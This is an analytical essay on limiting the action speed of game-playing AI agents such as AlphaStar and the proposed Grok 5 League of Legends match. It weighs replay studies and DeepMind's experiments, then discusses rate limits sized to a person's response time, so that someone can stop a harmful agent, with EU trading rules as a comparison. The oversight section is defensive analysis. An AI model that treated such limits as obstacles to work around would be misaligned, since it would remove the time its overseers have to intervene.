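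The designer can also solve the formula for W, the target width, to find how accurate a faster click should be. A player who covers the same 700 pixels in 300 milliseconds can reliably hit only targets at least about 233 pixels wide, and at 200 milliseconds the minimum rises to 700. The limiter could scatter the agent's clicks over an area that wide. Because the formula includes distance, two quick clicks in the same place would stay accurate, which the proposal on Reddit would not allow.

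With these constants, a player who pulls a wounded soldier out of a fight by clicking on the soldier (400 milliseconds) and then on a wide patch of open ground (200 milliseconds) could make eight rescues in five seconds. AlphaStar's December limit allowed 50 agent actions in that time, and each could have moved a different soldier. Pressing a key to train new soldiers requires no aiming, so the rule, unlike a strict burst limit, would not slow production.

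Human physical limits are hard to impose on AlphaStar because it has no hand or mouse pointer. A designer would have to invent a pointer, track its position and decide how the agent selects a scattered group of units. A person might drag a box around the units or recall a control group, and these take very different amounts of time. The constants for modeling movement also vary between people and between mice, so the designer would still need a reference human. Some participants also wanted to model eye movements, wrist speed, tired fingers and mild strain injuries. Another participant considered precision as much of an advantage as speed, but still preferred lowering the action rate to adding random errors.

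### What the agent can see

A restricted view limits an agent's speed indirectly, because the agent has to use time and actions to look around the map. Unlike the December version, the prototype that lost to MaNa in January could see and act only within its camera view. DeepMind reported that this prototype was almost as strong as the version without a camera, with over 7,000 rating points on DeepMind's internal leaderboard. MaNa's win doesn't contradict this, since it was one game against an agent trained for only seven days.

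The October version had a looser camera restriction. According to Vinyals and colleagues, AlphaStar still received a list of all observable units, but the list left out some details of enemy units outside the camera view. It could target any location on the map, but only units that were in view. The restriction lowered the win rate against the built-in Elite bot from 96% to 87%, at least at the stage when agents had trained only on human games.

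A real camera pointed at a monitor would be stricter, because the agent would get no list of units and would have to recognise each one from the picture. But it wouldn't reproduce human sight, because a camera can record the whole screen sharply, while a person sees sharply only near the centre of their gaze and has to keep moving their eyes. Likewise, a robot arm moving a real mouse would be limited by its motors, which might be faster than a human hand.

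### The Grok 5 challenge

Elon Musk proposed a match of this kind on 25 November 2025, to see whether Grok 5, a model his company xAI was planning, could beat the best human team at League of Legends in 2026. In this game, two teams of five compete, and each player mainly controls one character. GameRevolution's *Elon Musk wants LoL World 2025 champions to face his Grok AI* quotes his two conditions. Grok could look at the monitor only through a camera, "seeing no more than what a person with 20/20 vision would see", and it would have "reaction latency and click rate no faster than human".

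The first condition imposes a human physical limit, but the second limits speed itself, without specifying which statistic to use. For MaNa's StarCraft game, a "human" rate could mean 270 APM or 615. A "human" reaction latency could mean an average of 250 milliseconds or a minimum of 200, and only the average would allow much faster reactions at important moments. The conditions also don't specify how accurately Grok may click or whether it must use a physical mouse.

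The press interpreted the unspecified limit in different ways. Sheep Esports' *Grok 5 wants to face the best LoL team* (2025) took it to mean average human capabilities, while International Business Times Australia's *Elon Musk's Grok AI vs Faker* took it to mean the speed of a professional player. *TLoL*, an article by a developer who had worked on AI for League of Legends, interpreted the condition as a way to stop Grok from winning on speed and precision alone.

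Slowness may be the bigger problem for a large language model. *TLoL* describes an experiment from the same week in which a user let Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 play the game through an ordinary computer. The model issued sensible commands but took too long over each one to win. A speed limit would not hinder such a model, but it would restrict a smaller network trained specifically for the game.

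Sheep Esports reported that T1, the reigning world champions, accepted the challenge and that a co-founder of Riot Games, the game's publisher, replied "Let's Discuss". In April 2026 T1's star player, Lee "Faker" Sang-hyeok, argued on Korean television that an AI able to react in zero seconds could dodge nearly every attack, so both sides should compete under the same reaction conditions. The terms were still unclear, as NOWnews' *LOL電競世紀對決！Faker霸氣喊話* reports that he said the two sides would set a reaction limit, while 楊's *Faker有望對決馬斯克AI！「人類直覺」會是重要武器* reports that he said only that there might be one.

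xAI did work on the game. PC Gamer's *A Grok update was apparently delayed* cites a Business Insider report that one of the company's "war rooms" was dedicated to teaching Grok to play it. But Grok 5 itself was late. Financial News' *Faker, Let's Compete* (2025) had expected it in the first quarter of 2026. On 10 November 2026, according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026), Musk was still predicting that Grok 5 would overtake a rival model in "2 or 3 months". By then the two sides do not appear to have agreed on terms or played a match, and Musk's forecast made one before the end of the year unlikely.

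## Whether short bursts decided AlphaStar's matches

The case for limiting bursts assumes that a few very fast seconds can win a match. Many of AlphaStar's critics believed this had happened against MaNa, while DeepMind attributed the wins to the agent's decisions. DeepMind pointed to AlphaStar's low average speed and to the high rating of the version with a camera, but neither is a comparison between an agent that can burst and one that can't.

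Irpan took a middle position. He thought that the faster of two otherwise equal players would win, but that speed was useless without a strategy. His main example was the fourth game against MaNa. AlphaStar relied on Stalkers, ranged soldiers that can instantly jump a short distance, and MaNa had Immortals, which normally beat them. AlphaStar wore the Immortals down until none were left, and it won the game. Irpan admired how well it judged when to advance and when to retreat, but he found it hard to see how MaNa had a chance against such good control.

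Speed and decisions are hard to separate in StarCraft II. Irpan suspects that an army of mostly Stalkers may only work with superhuman control. If so, AlphaStar's choice of army was a good decision partly because AlphaStar was fast. Suppose an agent with neither speed nor a good strategy would beat MaNa in 10% of games, one with speed alone in 20%, one with strategy alone in 30%, and one with both in 90%. Removing the last agent's speed would lower its win rate by 60 percentage points and removing its strategy would lower it by 70, so most of its wins depend on its speed and most also depend on its strategy.

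### Korzekwa's replay study

Korzekwa tried to settle the factual part of the dispute, whether AlphaStar fought faster than professionals do. He asked StarCraft players on Reddit to name exceptionally fast professionals, then found 51 recordings of tournament games that included at least one of them. He left out recordings that were too old to open or that repeated players, matchups or maps he already had, and stopped once he seemed to have enough data. He added AlphaStar's five December games against MaNa to the 15 games that remained.

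For each player, he used the program Scelight to divide the game into five-second bins and find the three highest peaks in actions per minute (APM). He then watched each peak in StarCraft II to judge whether the player was mainly fighting. He also recorded each player's speed in two to four stretches of combat.

In the second game AlphaStar was slower than MaNa both on average (180 APM to his 270) and in its fastest five seconds (495 APM to his 615), so a five-second limit set at MaNa's peak would never have slowed it. But MaNa reached his peak through rapid switching in the opening, while AlphaStar reached its own in the battle that probably won it the game. It moved its army into MaNa's base while keeping the units together, shot the most vulnerable enemies first, lifted others off the ground to disable them, and then attacked his workers. It also gave a few orders at its own base.

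Korzekwa's impression was that AlphaStar saved many of the actions it was allowed for moments like this. The threshold argument predicts such behaviour, but under the December limits AlphaStar could save actions for a minute at most, so playing slowly in the opening could not have given it extra actions for a battle at the end.

The rest of the study shows how unusual AlphaStar's combat speed was.

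| Speed over five seconds | APM |
|---|---|
| Professionals, frequent peaks outside combat | about 550 to 600 |
| Professionals, most combat peaks | about 200 to 350 |
| Fastest human combat that Korzekwa could accept with confidence | 400 to 450 |
| Lowest combat peak of a winning professional | 215 |
| Lowest peak in any of AlphaStar's five wins over MaNa | just under 500 |

AlphaStar averaged more than 400 APM in combat for five seconds on 14 occasions, and more than 500 APM for over five seconds on six occasions. At 495 APM, a player gives about 41 commands in five seconds, compared with 17 to 29 for a professional at 200 to 350 APM. The player could use each of the extra 12 to 25 commands to save a soldier or pick a better target. The 14 occasions add up to 70 seconds, or about 2% of five ten-minute games. Korzekwa may have missed others, because he took only about ten readings per game.

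He concluded that AlphaStar's speed advantage was large enough to have substantially influenced the match, and that AlphaStar probably won through speed. He was less sure of the second claim, and thought many of DeepMind's critics underestimated how hard it was to prove. He had great difficulty separating the precise commands in a fight from production orders and idle clicks, though he had expected the comparison to be easy because a replay is just a list of commands. He expected some uncertainty to remain even if he spent months learning the game and writing his own software.

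### How reliable the figures are

Korzekwa lists five possible sources of error, which don't all bias the comparison in the same direction. One is his choice of players, which relied on a small number of Reddit users and friends, so he may have missed someone faster. But because he was looking for fast players, a typical professional is probably slower than his figures suggest, and AlphaStar's lead over such a player would be larger.

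Another is that he decided for himself what counted as combat, and he is not an expert on the game. He says he recorded the highest peaks first, so he knew how fast the player had been when he classified them. He also discounted the fastest human peaks because they mixed fighting with production. AlphaStar's peak in the second game also included a little production, which the figure of 495 APM apparently counts. If he had counted the human peaks in full, the gap would be smaller.

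He also found that Scelight's event times were off by a few seconds. With five-second bins, this could match a burst with the wrong moment, making a production peak look like a combat peak or the reverse.

Korzekwa acknowledges that the length of the bins is somewhat arbitrary. He chose five seconds because some StarCraft players were already using it. If an agent sends 50 commands in 2.5 seconds and a boundary falls halfway through, each bin gets 25 commands, or 300 APM. Averaging can also hide a very short burst that falls within one bin. An agent that sends 22 commands in one second and ten over the next four averages 384 APM, which would look like fast human play. We therefore can't tell from the study how much AlphaStar gained from bursts of a second or less, which the strictest proposed limits would remove.

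The last source of error is that Scelight leaves some actions out. Korzekwa knew that it ignored camera movements, which he thought was probably right, but he had not examined its code closely. Its figures are also lower than DeepMind's. DeepMind gave averages of 277 APM for AlphaStar and 390 for MaNa, and Korzekwa's averages for the second game are about a third lower for both. Part of the difference may come from the other games that DeepMind included, and the rest could come from how the software counts targeted orders or from StarCraft's two clocks. Since both players' figures are lower by a similar proportion, the comparison between them should still hold. But Korzekwa's 495 APM isn't comparable with the readings of over 1,000 that viewers saw on the game's own meter.

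Korzekwa adds that AlphaStar's bursts contained no spam clicking and were perfectly accurate. DeepMind's note about the agent's *effective* bursts supports him, so the repeated orders that Vinyals described probably occurred mostly outside battle.

Korzekwa's table entry of 215 APM deserves more caution. He argued that if people can win at the highest level without exceeding some speed, it is not unreasonable to hold AlphaStar to it. But the figure comes from a single winner, whose faster moments he may have missed. That player was also facing a human, so the game doesn't show whether 215 APM would be enough against AlphaStar.

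### From a speed advantage to a win

Even if every figure in the study is right, it shows only that AlphaStar was faster in combat. Korzekwa writes that just under 500 APM was the lowest peak AlphaStar "needed" to win a game, but his data can't show whether a lower peak would have been enough, because nobody had the same agents play MaNa again with their bursts removed.

The 5–0 score doesn't help much in settling whether short bursts decided the matches. An agent that beat MaNa 70% of the time would win all five games in about one series out of six. MaNa also played a different agent in each game, so the series tested each one only once. Some of the five may have depended on unit control far more than others.

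AlphaStar had other advantages in the same games. Korzekwa thinks its view of the whole map made it easier to control units in several places at once, which it did very effectively against MaNa. In one game MaNa sent in Dark Templar, which are nearly invisible until a detector reveals them. According to Irpan, AlphaStar began building detectors as soon as the Dark Templar came within range. A person would have had to notice a faint shimmer on the screen, but AlphaStar received each unit's type and position as data. Ordering a detector takes very few actions, so a burst limit would not have removed this advantage.

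AlphaStar's economic choices are better evidence for DeepMind's view. Irpan observed that it kept building workers for longer than professionals usually do, which delayed its second base but gave it spare workers if MaNa killed some. This doesn't require special speed. Irpan claimed only that professionals could now reasonably debate the strategy, not that it was clearly better.

MaNa's win in January shows that fast control was not always enough to win. DeepMind did not mention a stricter speed limit for that game, and the agent lost after MaNa exploited how poorly it managed its units. Korzekwa considered three explanations. The agent may have struggled with the camera, which it had to use actions to move. It may have needed more training. Or all the AlphaStar agents may have had weaknesses that a good player could exploit, and MaNa had now found one.

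He thought the first two explanations more likely. The agent seemed less able than its predecessors to deal with events on opposite sides of the map. It had also trained only as long as the agents that beat TLO, which had lost 94% of their training games against the agents that beat MaNa. But he could not rule out the third explanation, because nobody outside DeepMind had seen whether the earlier agents ever learned to resist such an attack. If they had not, they may have won the December games with their bursts before MaNa had time to find the weakness.

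### Training AlphaStar under other limits

In a later experiment that varied only the action limit, Vinyals and colleagues at DeepMind trained separate versions of AlphaStar with limits from 0% to 200% of the standard one, and another with no limit. To save computing time, they used one map, played only Protoss against Protoss, and trained each version for less time than the full system. They rated each version on 11,000 games against a fixed group of other agents.

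The table gives each version's rating. The second column is based on the assumption that Vinyals and colleagues directly scaled the standard limit of 22 actions per five seconds. The last column gives estimates of how often each version would beat the standard one. These are ranges because Vinyals and colleagues write their rating formula in two slightly inconsistent forms.

| Limit | Actions per 5 seconds | Rating | Expected wins against the standard version |
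|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0–2% |
| 10% | about 2 | 1,145 | 16–27% |
| 25% | 5 or 6 | 1,419 | 38–43% |
| 50% | 11 | 1,536 | about 50% |
| 100% | 22 | 1,540 | 50% |
| 200% | 44 | 1,411 | 37–42% |
| None | no limit | 1,392 | 36–41% |

Halving the limit lowered AlphaStar's rating by only four points, which is far too little to matter. Vinyals and colleagues' summary of the upper half of the table, that reducing the limit substantially reduces performance, therefore holds at 25% and below but not at 50%. Even the version limited to 10%, or about 26 actions a minute, was rated 542 points above the game's built-in Elite bot, so AlphaStar's decisions clearly gave it a large advantage over opponents of that standard without any bursts.

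The lower half of the table surprised DeepMind, since the versions with looser limits were weaker. Being allowed to act faster can't in itself make an agent worse, because the agent can always decline to use the extra actions. If Π(L) is the set of strategies that obey a limit L, and L′ is a looser limit, then every strategy in Π(L) is also in Π(L′), so

max over Π(L) of V(π) ≤ max over Π(L′) of V(π),

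where V(π) is the rating that a strategy π achieves against the test opponents. The best strategy available under the 200% limit is therefore at least as good as the best one under the standard limit. The training must have failed to find it.

Vinyals and colleagues suggest that the faster agents may have spent their training refining their control of units instead of learning varied strategies. Irpan had suggested tighter limits to test for the same effect. The lower ratings of the faster versions fit this idea, but there are other possible explanations. Training ended after a fixed number of steps, so if each step was one decision by the agent, a version that acted more often would have completed fewer games.

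Chance may also account for some of the difference. Vinyals and colleagues give one rating for each limit, and a second agent trained under the same limit might have turned out stronger or weaker, even though 11,000 games make the rating of a particular agent quite precise. The simplified training also left out the *exploiters*, agents trained to find the others' weaknesses. In a separate experiment, adding them raised the rating from 1,540 to 1,824. Exploiters might have beaten a fast agent that relied too heavily on its control of units, and so pushed it to learn more strategies.

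### Why games between agents don't measure the advantage over people

The standard version outperformed the one with twice its limit, but this doesn't rule out that bursts helped in the December matches, because MaNa was not among the test opponents. They were all agents, 57 of them if none appears twice. Most came from AlphaStar's own training and presumably played under its standard limit.

An agent can counter fast control in ways a person can't. It never misses with the mouse, and it can direct units on two sides of a battle without moving a hand between them. An attack from three directions may therefore gain little against another agent but still overwhelm a professional. Suppose a hypothetical fast agent wins 45% of its games against agents and 90% against professionals, while a slower one with better strategies wins 55% against agents and 70% against professionals. The slower agent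 would rank higher in a test between agents, even though the fast one beats professionals much more often.

What we would want to know is how much AlphaStar's chance of beating MaNa falls when only the limit changes. If W(L, o) is the chance of beating opponent o under limit L, that quantity is

W(loose, MaNa) − W(tight, MaNa).

DeepMind measured the same difference with other agents in place of MaNa, and the experiment provides no way to calculate the difference for MaNa from the difference for those agents. The two could even have opposite signs, as they do in the example.

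DeepMind also trained each version from the start under its own limit, so the versions differ in the strategies they learned as well as in speed. This design is right for finding which limit produces the best agent after a given amount of training, but it is less suited to measuring what the bursts contributed to a particular win, because the strategy should stay the same in that comparison.

Vinyals and colleagues ran another test that did keep the strategy the same. They made the version that had learned only from human games play against itself under limits from 0% to 200% of the standard one. They report that the standard limit did not affect its performance. This is probably because an agent that imitates people rarely tries to take more than 22 different actions in five seconds, so the limiter has almost nothing to drop and raising the limit can't help.

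This version was also much weaker than the ones that beat MaNa, ranking above 84% of players on the public servers. It had never been trained to win, and such training can push an agent's speed beyond the human range. The test shows that the limit leaves enough room for ordinary human-like play, but not how much an agent trained to win could gain from a looser limit.

### What changed between the two versions

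Comparing AlphaStar before and after DeepMind tightened the limit is another way to look for the effect of bursts, though the two versions differed in many other ways, which Vinyals and colleagues and DeepMind's January announcement describe.

| | December 2018 | October 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit over 5 seconds | 50 actions | 22 non-duplicate actions |
| View | Whole map | Camera |
| Races | Protoss against Protoss | All three, against all three |
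| Maps | One | Four |
| Training | 14 days, 16 AI chips per agent | 44 days, 32 AI chips per agent |
| Opponents | Two professionals | Players matched by the public servers |
| Result | 10 wins in 10 games | 61 wins in 90 games |

The drop from winning 100% of games to 68% is weak evidence of a large loss of strength unless one also knows who the opponents were, because the ranking system pairs players with similar ratings. A player whose rating has settled wins about half of their games, whether they are a beginner or a champion.

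Ratings allow a better comparison. Vinyals and colleagues estimated TLO's rating at 6,334 from his 200 most recent matches. By the formula they used for the public servers, the October version of AlphaStar would beat a player with that rating in about 46% of games as Protoss, 31% as Terran and 19% as Zerg. The December version had beaten TLO in all five of their games. But he played Protoss in those games, which was not his usual race, and most of the matches used to estimate his rating were presumably with his usual race. The October version might have won more often if he had played Protoss against it.

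DeepMind had also estimated in January that the agents that beat MaNa would be rated at nearly 7,000 points. The October Protoss agent reached 6,275. DeepMind based the January estimate on its internal league and the October rating on games against people on the public servers. The January estimate may be too high if those agents were better at beating other agents than at beating people.

We can't tell whether the other changes made AlphaStar stronger or weaker overall. The camera made it weaker in DeepMind's tests, and having to play on four maps probably did too, but the longer training and the new exploiters should have made it stronger. Even if the lower limit weakened AlphaStar a great deal, better training might have made the October version just as strong as the December one.

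Korzekwa noticed that the agents on the public servers made strange mistakes, such as blocking the way into their own bases with buildings, crowding their units into dangerous bottlenecks and sticking with failing strategies. He thought insufficient training or the new restrictions, which included the camera, could be responsible. Alternatively, one could argue that AlphaStar had always made such mistakes but had previously made up for them with its speed.

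The October results show that an agent can reach Grandmaster level, the top league on the public servers, without bursts as large as those the December limits allowed, but they don't show whether AlphaStar could have beaten MaNa 5–0 without them. DeepMind could have tested this by training two versions on the same map, with the same view and amount of training but different limits, and having MaNa play both. Telling a 90% win rate from a 70% one with reasonable confidence takes about 60 games with each version, far more than the five he played. He would learn the agents' weaknesses over that many games, so DeepMind would have to mix the two versions at random without telling him which he was facing.

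## Which human figure should set the limit, and for what purpose

Testing whether bursts decided AlphaStar's matches would require a tighter limit, and human play is the obvious basis for one. The most complete published figures come from the 2019 online games. For each of StarCraft's three races, Vinyals and colleagues give the mean, 99.9th percentile and maximum actions per minute (APM), both for AlphaStar and for people on the same servers. These figures appear to use the game's own count.

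| | Terran | Protoss | Zerg |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, mean | 260 | 234 | 317 |
| AlphaStar, mean | 200 | 205 | 259 |
| People, 99.9th percentile | 789 | 907 | 1,663 |
| AlphaStar, 99.9th percentile | 554 | 537 | 823 |
| People, maximum | 890 | 1,814 | 4,199 |
| AlphaStar, maximum | 755 | 621 | 1,192 |

The original has no row labels, but the lower peaks must be AlphaStar's, because Vinyals and colleagues write that its peaks were substantially lower than people's.

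They don't say whether these people were AlphaStar's opponents. If they were, they were much better than ordinary players, because the ranking system matched AlphaStar with people near its own rating. There would also have been few of them, since only 21 of AlphaStar's final 90 games were against Terran players. If each game lasted ten minutes, those 21 games would contain about 2,500 five-second periods, and the 99.9th percentile for Terran would depend on the two or three fastest periods.

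The length of the measured period is also missing. A rate of 1,663 APM means 139 actions over five seconds, but only 28 over one second.

### From human figures to limits

The next table converts each human figure into a limit on agent actions per five-second period. One agent action can add as many as three to the game's count, so the last two columns give the limit if every action counts once and if every action counts three times. An agent that acts at every time-step takes 111 actions in five seconds, so a limit of 111 or more has no effect.

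| Human figure | APM | Agent actions per 5 s, counted once | Agent actions per 5 s, counted three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, Protoss | 234 | 19 | 6 |
| Mean, Terran | 260 | 21 | 7 |
| Mean, Zerg | 317 | 26 | 8 |
| 99.9th percentile, Terran | 789 | 65 | 21 |
| 99.9th percentile, Protoss | 907 | 75 | 25 |
| 99.9th percentile, Zerg | 1,663 | 138 | 46 |
| Maximum, Terran | 890 | 74 | 24 |
| Maximum, Protoss | 1,814 | 151 | 50 |
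| Maximum, Zerg | 4,199 | 349 | 116 |

The Zerg maximum is useless as a limit. It amounts to 70 actions a second (4,200 APM), or about three per time-step, while AlphaStar could take only one per time-step. Even if the game counted each of AlphaStar's actions as three, its meter would show no more than about 4,000 APM. AlphaStar could exceed the maximum only by having the game repeat a command, so the limit would hardly protect an opponent.

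The human means are far too strict as five-second limits. They would forbid ordinary human play, because people exceed their own average whenever they are busy. If the same figures capped the average over a whole game, they would have allowed everything AlphaStar did online, since its average was below the human average for every race.

The 99.9th percentiles are more reasonable limits. A person exceeds this level in one period out of a thousand, or about once in eight ten-minute games. AlphaStar never exceeded it online with any race, but DeepMind's limiter was already restraining it, so we can't tell how fast it would have played with the human percentile as its only limit.

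DeepMind's October limit of 22 actions per five seconds is close to two different human figures, depending on how actions are counted. If each action counts once, the limit is 264 APM, almost exactly the human mean for Terran. If each counts three times, it is 792 APM, almost exactly the 99.9th percentile for Terran, a speed that people reach once in a thousand periods. Both matches may be coincidences, but they show that a limit can't be compared with human speed until the designer has specified what counts as an action.

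### Why the highest human speeds are the least reliable

Between the slowest race and the fastest, the three human means differ by a factor of 1.4, the 99.9th percentiles by 2.1, and the maxima by 4.7. Zerg players produce many soldiers at once by holding down or repeatedly pressing a single key, as Serral did, so their highest speeds, nearly five times those of Terran players, reflect the keyboard's repeat rate more than the speed of their hands.

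Removing redundant commands doesn't solve this. Vinyals and colleagues also published effective actions per minute (EPM), which StarCraft II calculates by excluding redundant commands. For human Zerg players, this lowers the mean from 317 to 205 but the maximum only from 4,199 to 4,166. The Protoss maximum stays at 1,814. A player who holds a key to produce 30 soldiers gets 30 soldiers, so it is reasonable to count all 30 commands as effective.

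Competition rules also determine what a person may do with a key or a mouse. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) cites an article reporting that players were disqualified from tournaments for using a mouse with programmable commands. One player says that most StarCraft tournaments allow rapid-fire keys. A limit based on the human maximum would therefore depend on both what people can do and what referees permit.

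Another weakness of a maximum is that it can only rise as the sample grows. If DeepMind had collected ten times as many games, the mean would probably have changed little, but one player with an unusual keyboard setting could have doubled the maximum. A percentile is steadier because a single reading barely moves it in a large sample.

For every race, AlphaStar averaged fewer actions per minute (APM) than people did but more effective actions per minute (EPM): 183 against 174 for Terran, 187 against 165 for Protoss, and 211 against 205 for Zerg. The game classed about two thirds of the human actions as effective, compared with 81% to 92% of AlphaStar's.

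We can use these figures to apply the adjustment that one participant in DeepMind's Reddit session suggested. For Terran, people averaged 174 effective actions a minute. About 91.5% of AlphaStar's actions were effective, so it would match that rate at a mean of 190 APM. Its actual mean was 200. AlphaStar would easily have met a cap on average APM, but a cap adjusted for redundant commands would have slowed it slightly.

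### A limit for comparing judgement

None of these figures separates combat from the rest of the game. If the aim is to learn whether an agent makes better decisions than a professional, the limit matters most in combat, where extra speed can make up for poor decisions.

Korzekwa's study includes two figures that could set the limit: 400 to 450 APM over five seconds, the fastest combat he could confidently attribute to a professional, and 215 APM, the lowest combat peak of a professional who won. The higher limit would let an agent fight at the top of the human range in every battle, while the lower would require it to win at a speed that has been enough for a person.

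If an agent wins under a strict limit, speed is unlikely to be the reason, so its decisions or precision must explain the win. If it loses, it may have decided badly or been too slow. Under a generous limit, a loss is strong evidence of poor decisions because the agent had speed to spare, but a win could come from speed or good decisions. Someone who wants to claim that an agent has better judgement than people should therefore choose a strict limit and accept that some losses will be hard to interpret.

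One of Korzekwa's readers similarly suggested estimating human ability by eye and setting the limit slightly lower, since nobody knows exactly where that ability lies. A human opponent might then be slightly faster, but that would make a win by the agent more convincing.

The figure of 215 APM still needs better support. Let M be the winner's APM in their fastest five seconds of combat in a game between professionals. The lowest M in a collection of games is also an extreme, and adding games can lower it but never raise it. A game that ends after one successful trick might have an M close to zero, which would be far too low to be a sensible limit. A designer could instead use the tenth percentile of M, a speed that one winner in ten never exceeded. Estimating it would take at least 100 games, preferably several hundred, but Korzekwa examined only 15 between professionals.

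The designer would also have to convert the 215 APM figure into a limit on the agent's actions. At 215 APM, a player makes about 18 actions in five seconds. That allows an agent 18 actions if each counts once, or six if each counts three times. The conversion is also uncertain because Korzekwa's software may count actions differently from the game's meter. In DeepMind's training experiment, agents limited to five or six actions per five seconds were not much weaker than the standard version, so an agent could probably still play well with a limit of six, at least against other agents.

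If the claim concerns one particular opponent, it is better to base the limit on that player's wins than on a group's. An agent that beats MaNa while fighting no faster than he usually does when he wins has beaten him without acting faster. It may still click more accurately, which limits on actions don't prevent.

### Finding strategies that people can copy

Some people care less about who wins than about what they can learn from the agent. Canaan and colleagues give the early example of TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that in the early 1990s played certain opening rolls more safely than experts favoured at the time. Later computer analysis confirmed that the safer play was better, and it is now the standard choice for three of those rolls. People could adopt it at once because moving a backgammon piece takes no special speed.

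In StarCraft, an agent may find a strategy that works only at a speed the people learning from it can't reach. Irpan suspected this of AlphaStar's army of Stalkers. If an agent learns a strategy under a speed limit, it never acts faster than that limit, so anyone who can play at that speed can at least issue the commands in time. This is still true with a lower limit, but the agent will miss strategies that exceed the limit and that people could still carry out.

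Here the limit should match the person who will use the strategy. For a strong online player, the mean EPM of 165 to 205 is a better guide than the mean APM of 234 to 317, because an agent wastes fewer commands than a person. For a beginner, the limit would need to be much lower, perhaps nearer the 50 APM that Korzekwa averaged in an ordinary match.

A strict limit can do harm if it also applies to the agent's training opponents. If all the agents in training play at 100 APM, a slow, clumsy army might do well because no opponent is fast enough to exploit it. The strategy would then fail against a person who plays at 250 APM. The designer can avoid this by limiting the learning agent to 100 APM while its opponents play at full human speed.

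### Leaving time to stop an agent

A speed limit can also give a person time to intervene before an agent has done too much damage. A limit for this purpose should depend on how long the person takes to stop the agent, not on how fast people play.

Suppose the agent starts doing something harmful just after time s, and the person's command to stop takes effect at s + τ. The *response time* τ covers noticing the problem, deciding to intervene and making the agent stop. If the person can tolerate at most K harmful actions, the limit must ensure that

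N(s, s + τ] ≤ K for every s.

This is a sliding window of length τ that allows K actions. The window has to cover every possible starting time because nobody knows when the trouble will begin.

Suppose τ is 30 seconds, K is 10, and the agent can physically take ten actions a second. All the rules in the next table allow the same long-run average of 20 actions a minute.

| Rule | Most actions in any 30 seconds |
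|---|---|
| Sliding window: 10 per 30 seconds | 10 |
| Minimum gap of 3 seconds | 10 |
| Fixed bins: 10 per 30 seconds | 20 |
| Sliding window: 20 per minute | 20 |
| Sliding window: 1,200 per hour | 300 |
| Mean cap of 20 per minute over an eight-hour day | 300 |

Only the rules in the first two rows meet the requirement. Under the hourly limit or the mean cap, the agent could take 300 actions before anyone stopped it, 30 times as many as the person can tolerate.

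Other rules can work if the designer chooses their numbers with τ in mind. A sliding window of length w that allows n actions permits at most n⌈τ/w⌉ actions in the response time, because τ/w, rounded up, is the number of windows needed to cover it. A token bucket that holds σ tokens and refills at rate ρ permits at most σ + ρτ. If the bucket holds five tokens and refills at ten a minute, the agent can take at most ten actions in 30 seconds, although over longer periods its maximum average rate falls toward ten a minute.

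The designer should set τ to a high percentile of the person's response time, such as the 99th, rather than the average. Someone who usually reacts within 30 seconds may be on the phone, or may need several minutes to understand what has gone wrong. If that person takes five minutes on one occasion in twenty, an agent limited to 10 actions per 30 seconds could perform 100 actions before the person stops it. A cautious designer uses a long human delay when the purpose is intervention, and a low human speed when the purpose is comparing judgement.

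Counting actions also treats them all alike, though one large payment can do more harm than a thousand small ones. If c(a) is the most damage that action a could do, the designer can instead require the total of c over every period of length τ to stay below a tolerable amount. An action whose c(a) alone exceeds that amount then needs approval in advance, however slowly the agent acts.

### Average and burst limits in EU trading rules

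The European Union's rules for automated trading use an average for one purpose and limits on bursts for another. EU law gives firms that practise *high-frequency trading* extra duties, such as recording every order in time sequence. A firm counts as one of these if its equipment is built to minimise delay, its software handles orders without human intervention, and it sends messages (new orders, changes to orders and cancellations) at a high rate.

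Article 19 of Delegated Regulation 2017/565 defines the high rate as an average of at least two messages a second for any single financial instrument on a trading venue, or at least four a second across all instruments traded there.

An average is reasonable for this purpose, since regulators want to know what kind of business a firm runs and can learn little about that from one busy minute. It would be a poor speed limit because it allows large bursts. At an average of two messages a second, a firm could send 61,200 messages over a trading day of eight and a half hours. It could send them all in one minute, at 1,020 a second, without exceeding the average.

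Separate rules therefore deal with bursts. Delegated Regulation 2017/584 requires trading venues to limit how many orders each member may send per second. Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires the firms to cap their own messages and to limit the value and volume of their orders. The value and volume limits partly make up for the fact that message caps count every message alike. Neither regulation sets a number for the message caps, so venues and firms have to choose their own.

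Regulation 2017/589 also requires that a firm be able to cancel all its outstanding orders immediately in an emergency, and that its monitoring system raise an alert within five seconds of a problem. Those five seconds are only part of τ. If a firm caps itself at 100 messages a second and its staff take another 25 seconds to react, its software could send 3,000 messages in the 30 seconds before they stop it.

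The same regulation also requires the system to switch itself off after a strategy has run a set number of times in a row, and to stay off until a designated employee turns it back on. An AI agent could similarly take at most K actions and then wait for approval, however long that takes. This limit doesn't depend on anyone's reaction time, so it would protect better than a window when people are slow to respond, but the agent would spend much of its time waiting.

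### The view that speed needs no human limit

The former semi-professional who defended AlphaStar's bursts, a player who had regularly reached Grandmaster rank, thought the search for a human limit was misguided because he saw quick thinking as the main skill in StarCraft. He compared AlphaStar's matches to speed chess against AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program. A person would lose badly because AlphaZero finds better moves in the time available, not because the person can't move the pieces fast enough. He predicted that an AI with a mouse, a keyboard and human motor control would make largely the same "inhuman" plays.

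He also doubted that any limit would satisfy the critics. Even if DeepMind found an action rate that everyone accepted, critics could object next to AlphaStar's precise clicks, and then to its view of the screen. He thought anyone who mainly wanted to test long-term planning should choose a game that can't be won without it.

Speed counts as skill between people. Serral, a StarCraft II professional, doesn't have his action rate capped when his opponents are slower. Canaan and colleagues point out a double standard, in which players earn praise for knowing more or calculating further ahead than their opponents, but people may call the same advantages unfair when a machine has them.

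His claim about thinking speed is harder to assess. At the 99.9th percentile, people reach 671 to 1,259 effective actions a minute, depending on race, so their hands can sometimes move much faster than they usually do in battle. This fits his view that thinking is what holds players back, but many of those actions are probably repeated key presses, which need no aim, so they are weak evidence of how fast a person could direct individual units. His prediction about an AI with human motor control would be a better test. If such an agent stopped making the plays that people found inhuman, the prediction would fail, and thinking speed would not have been the main limit.

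Some writers argue that an agent should exploit any speed it has. Canaan and colleagues report that Haomiao Huang thought it good that AlphaStar had found a strategy that made the most of its unit control, because the research was meant to help solve complex problems outside games. They agree that a high action rate could be "extremely desirable" in real-world tasks that call for one. This view is sensible if the aim is performance. But it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether AlphaStar beat MaNa through better decisions, and it leaves out the person who may need to stop the agent.

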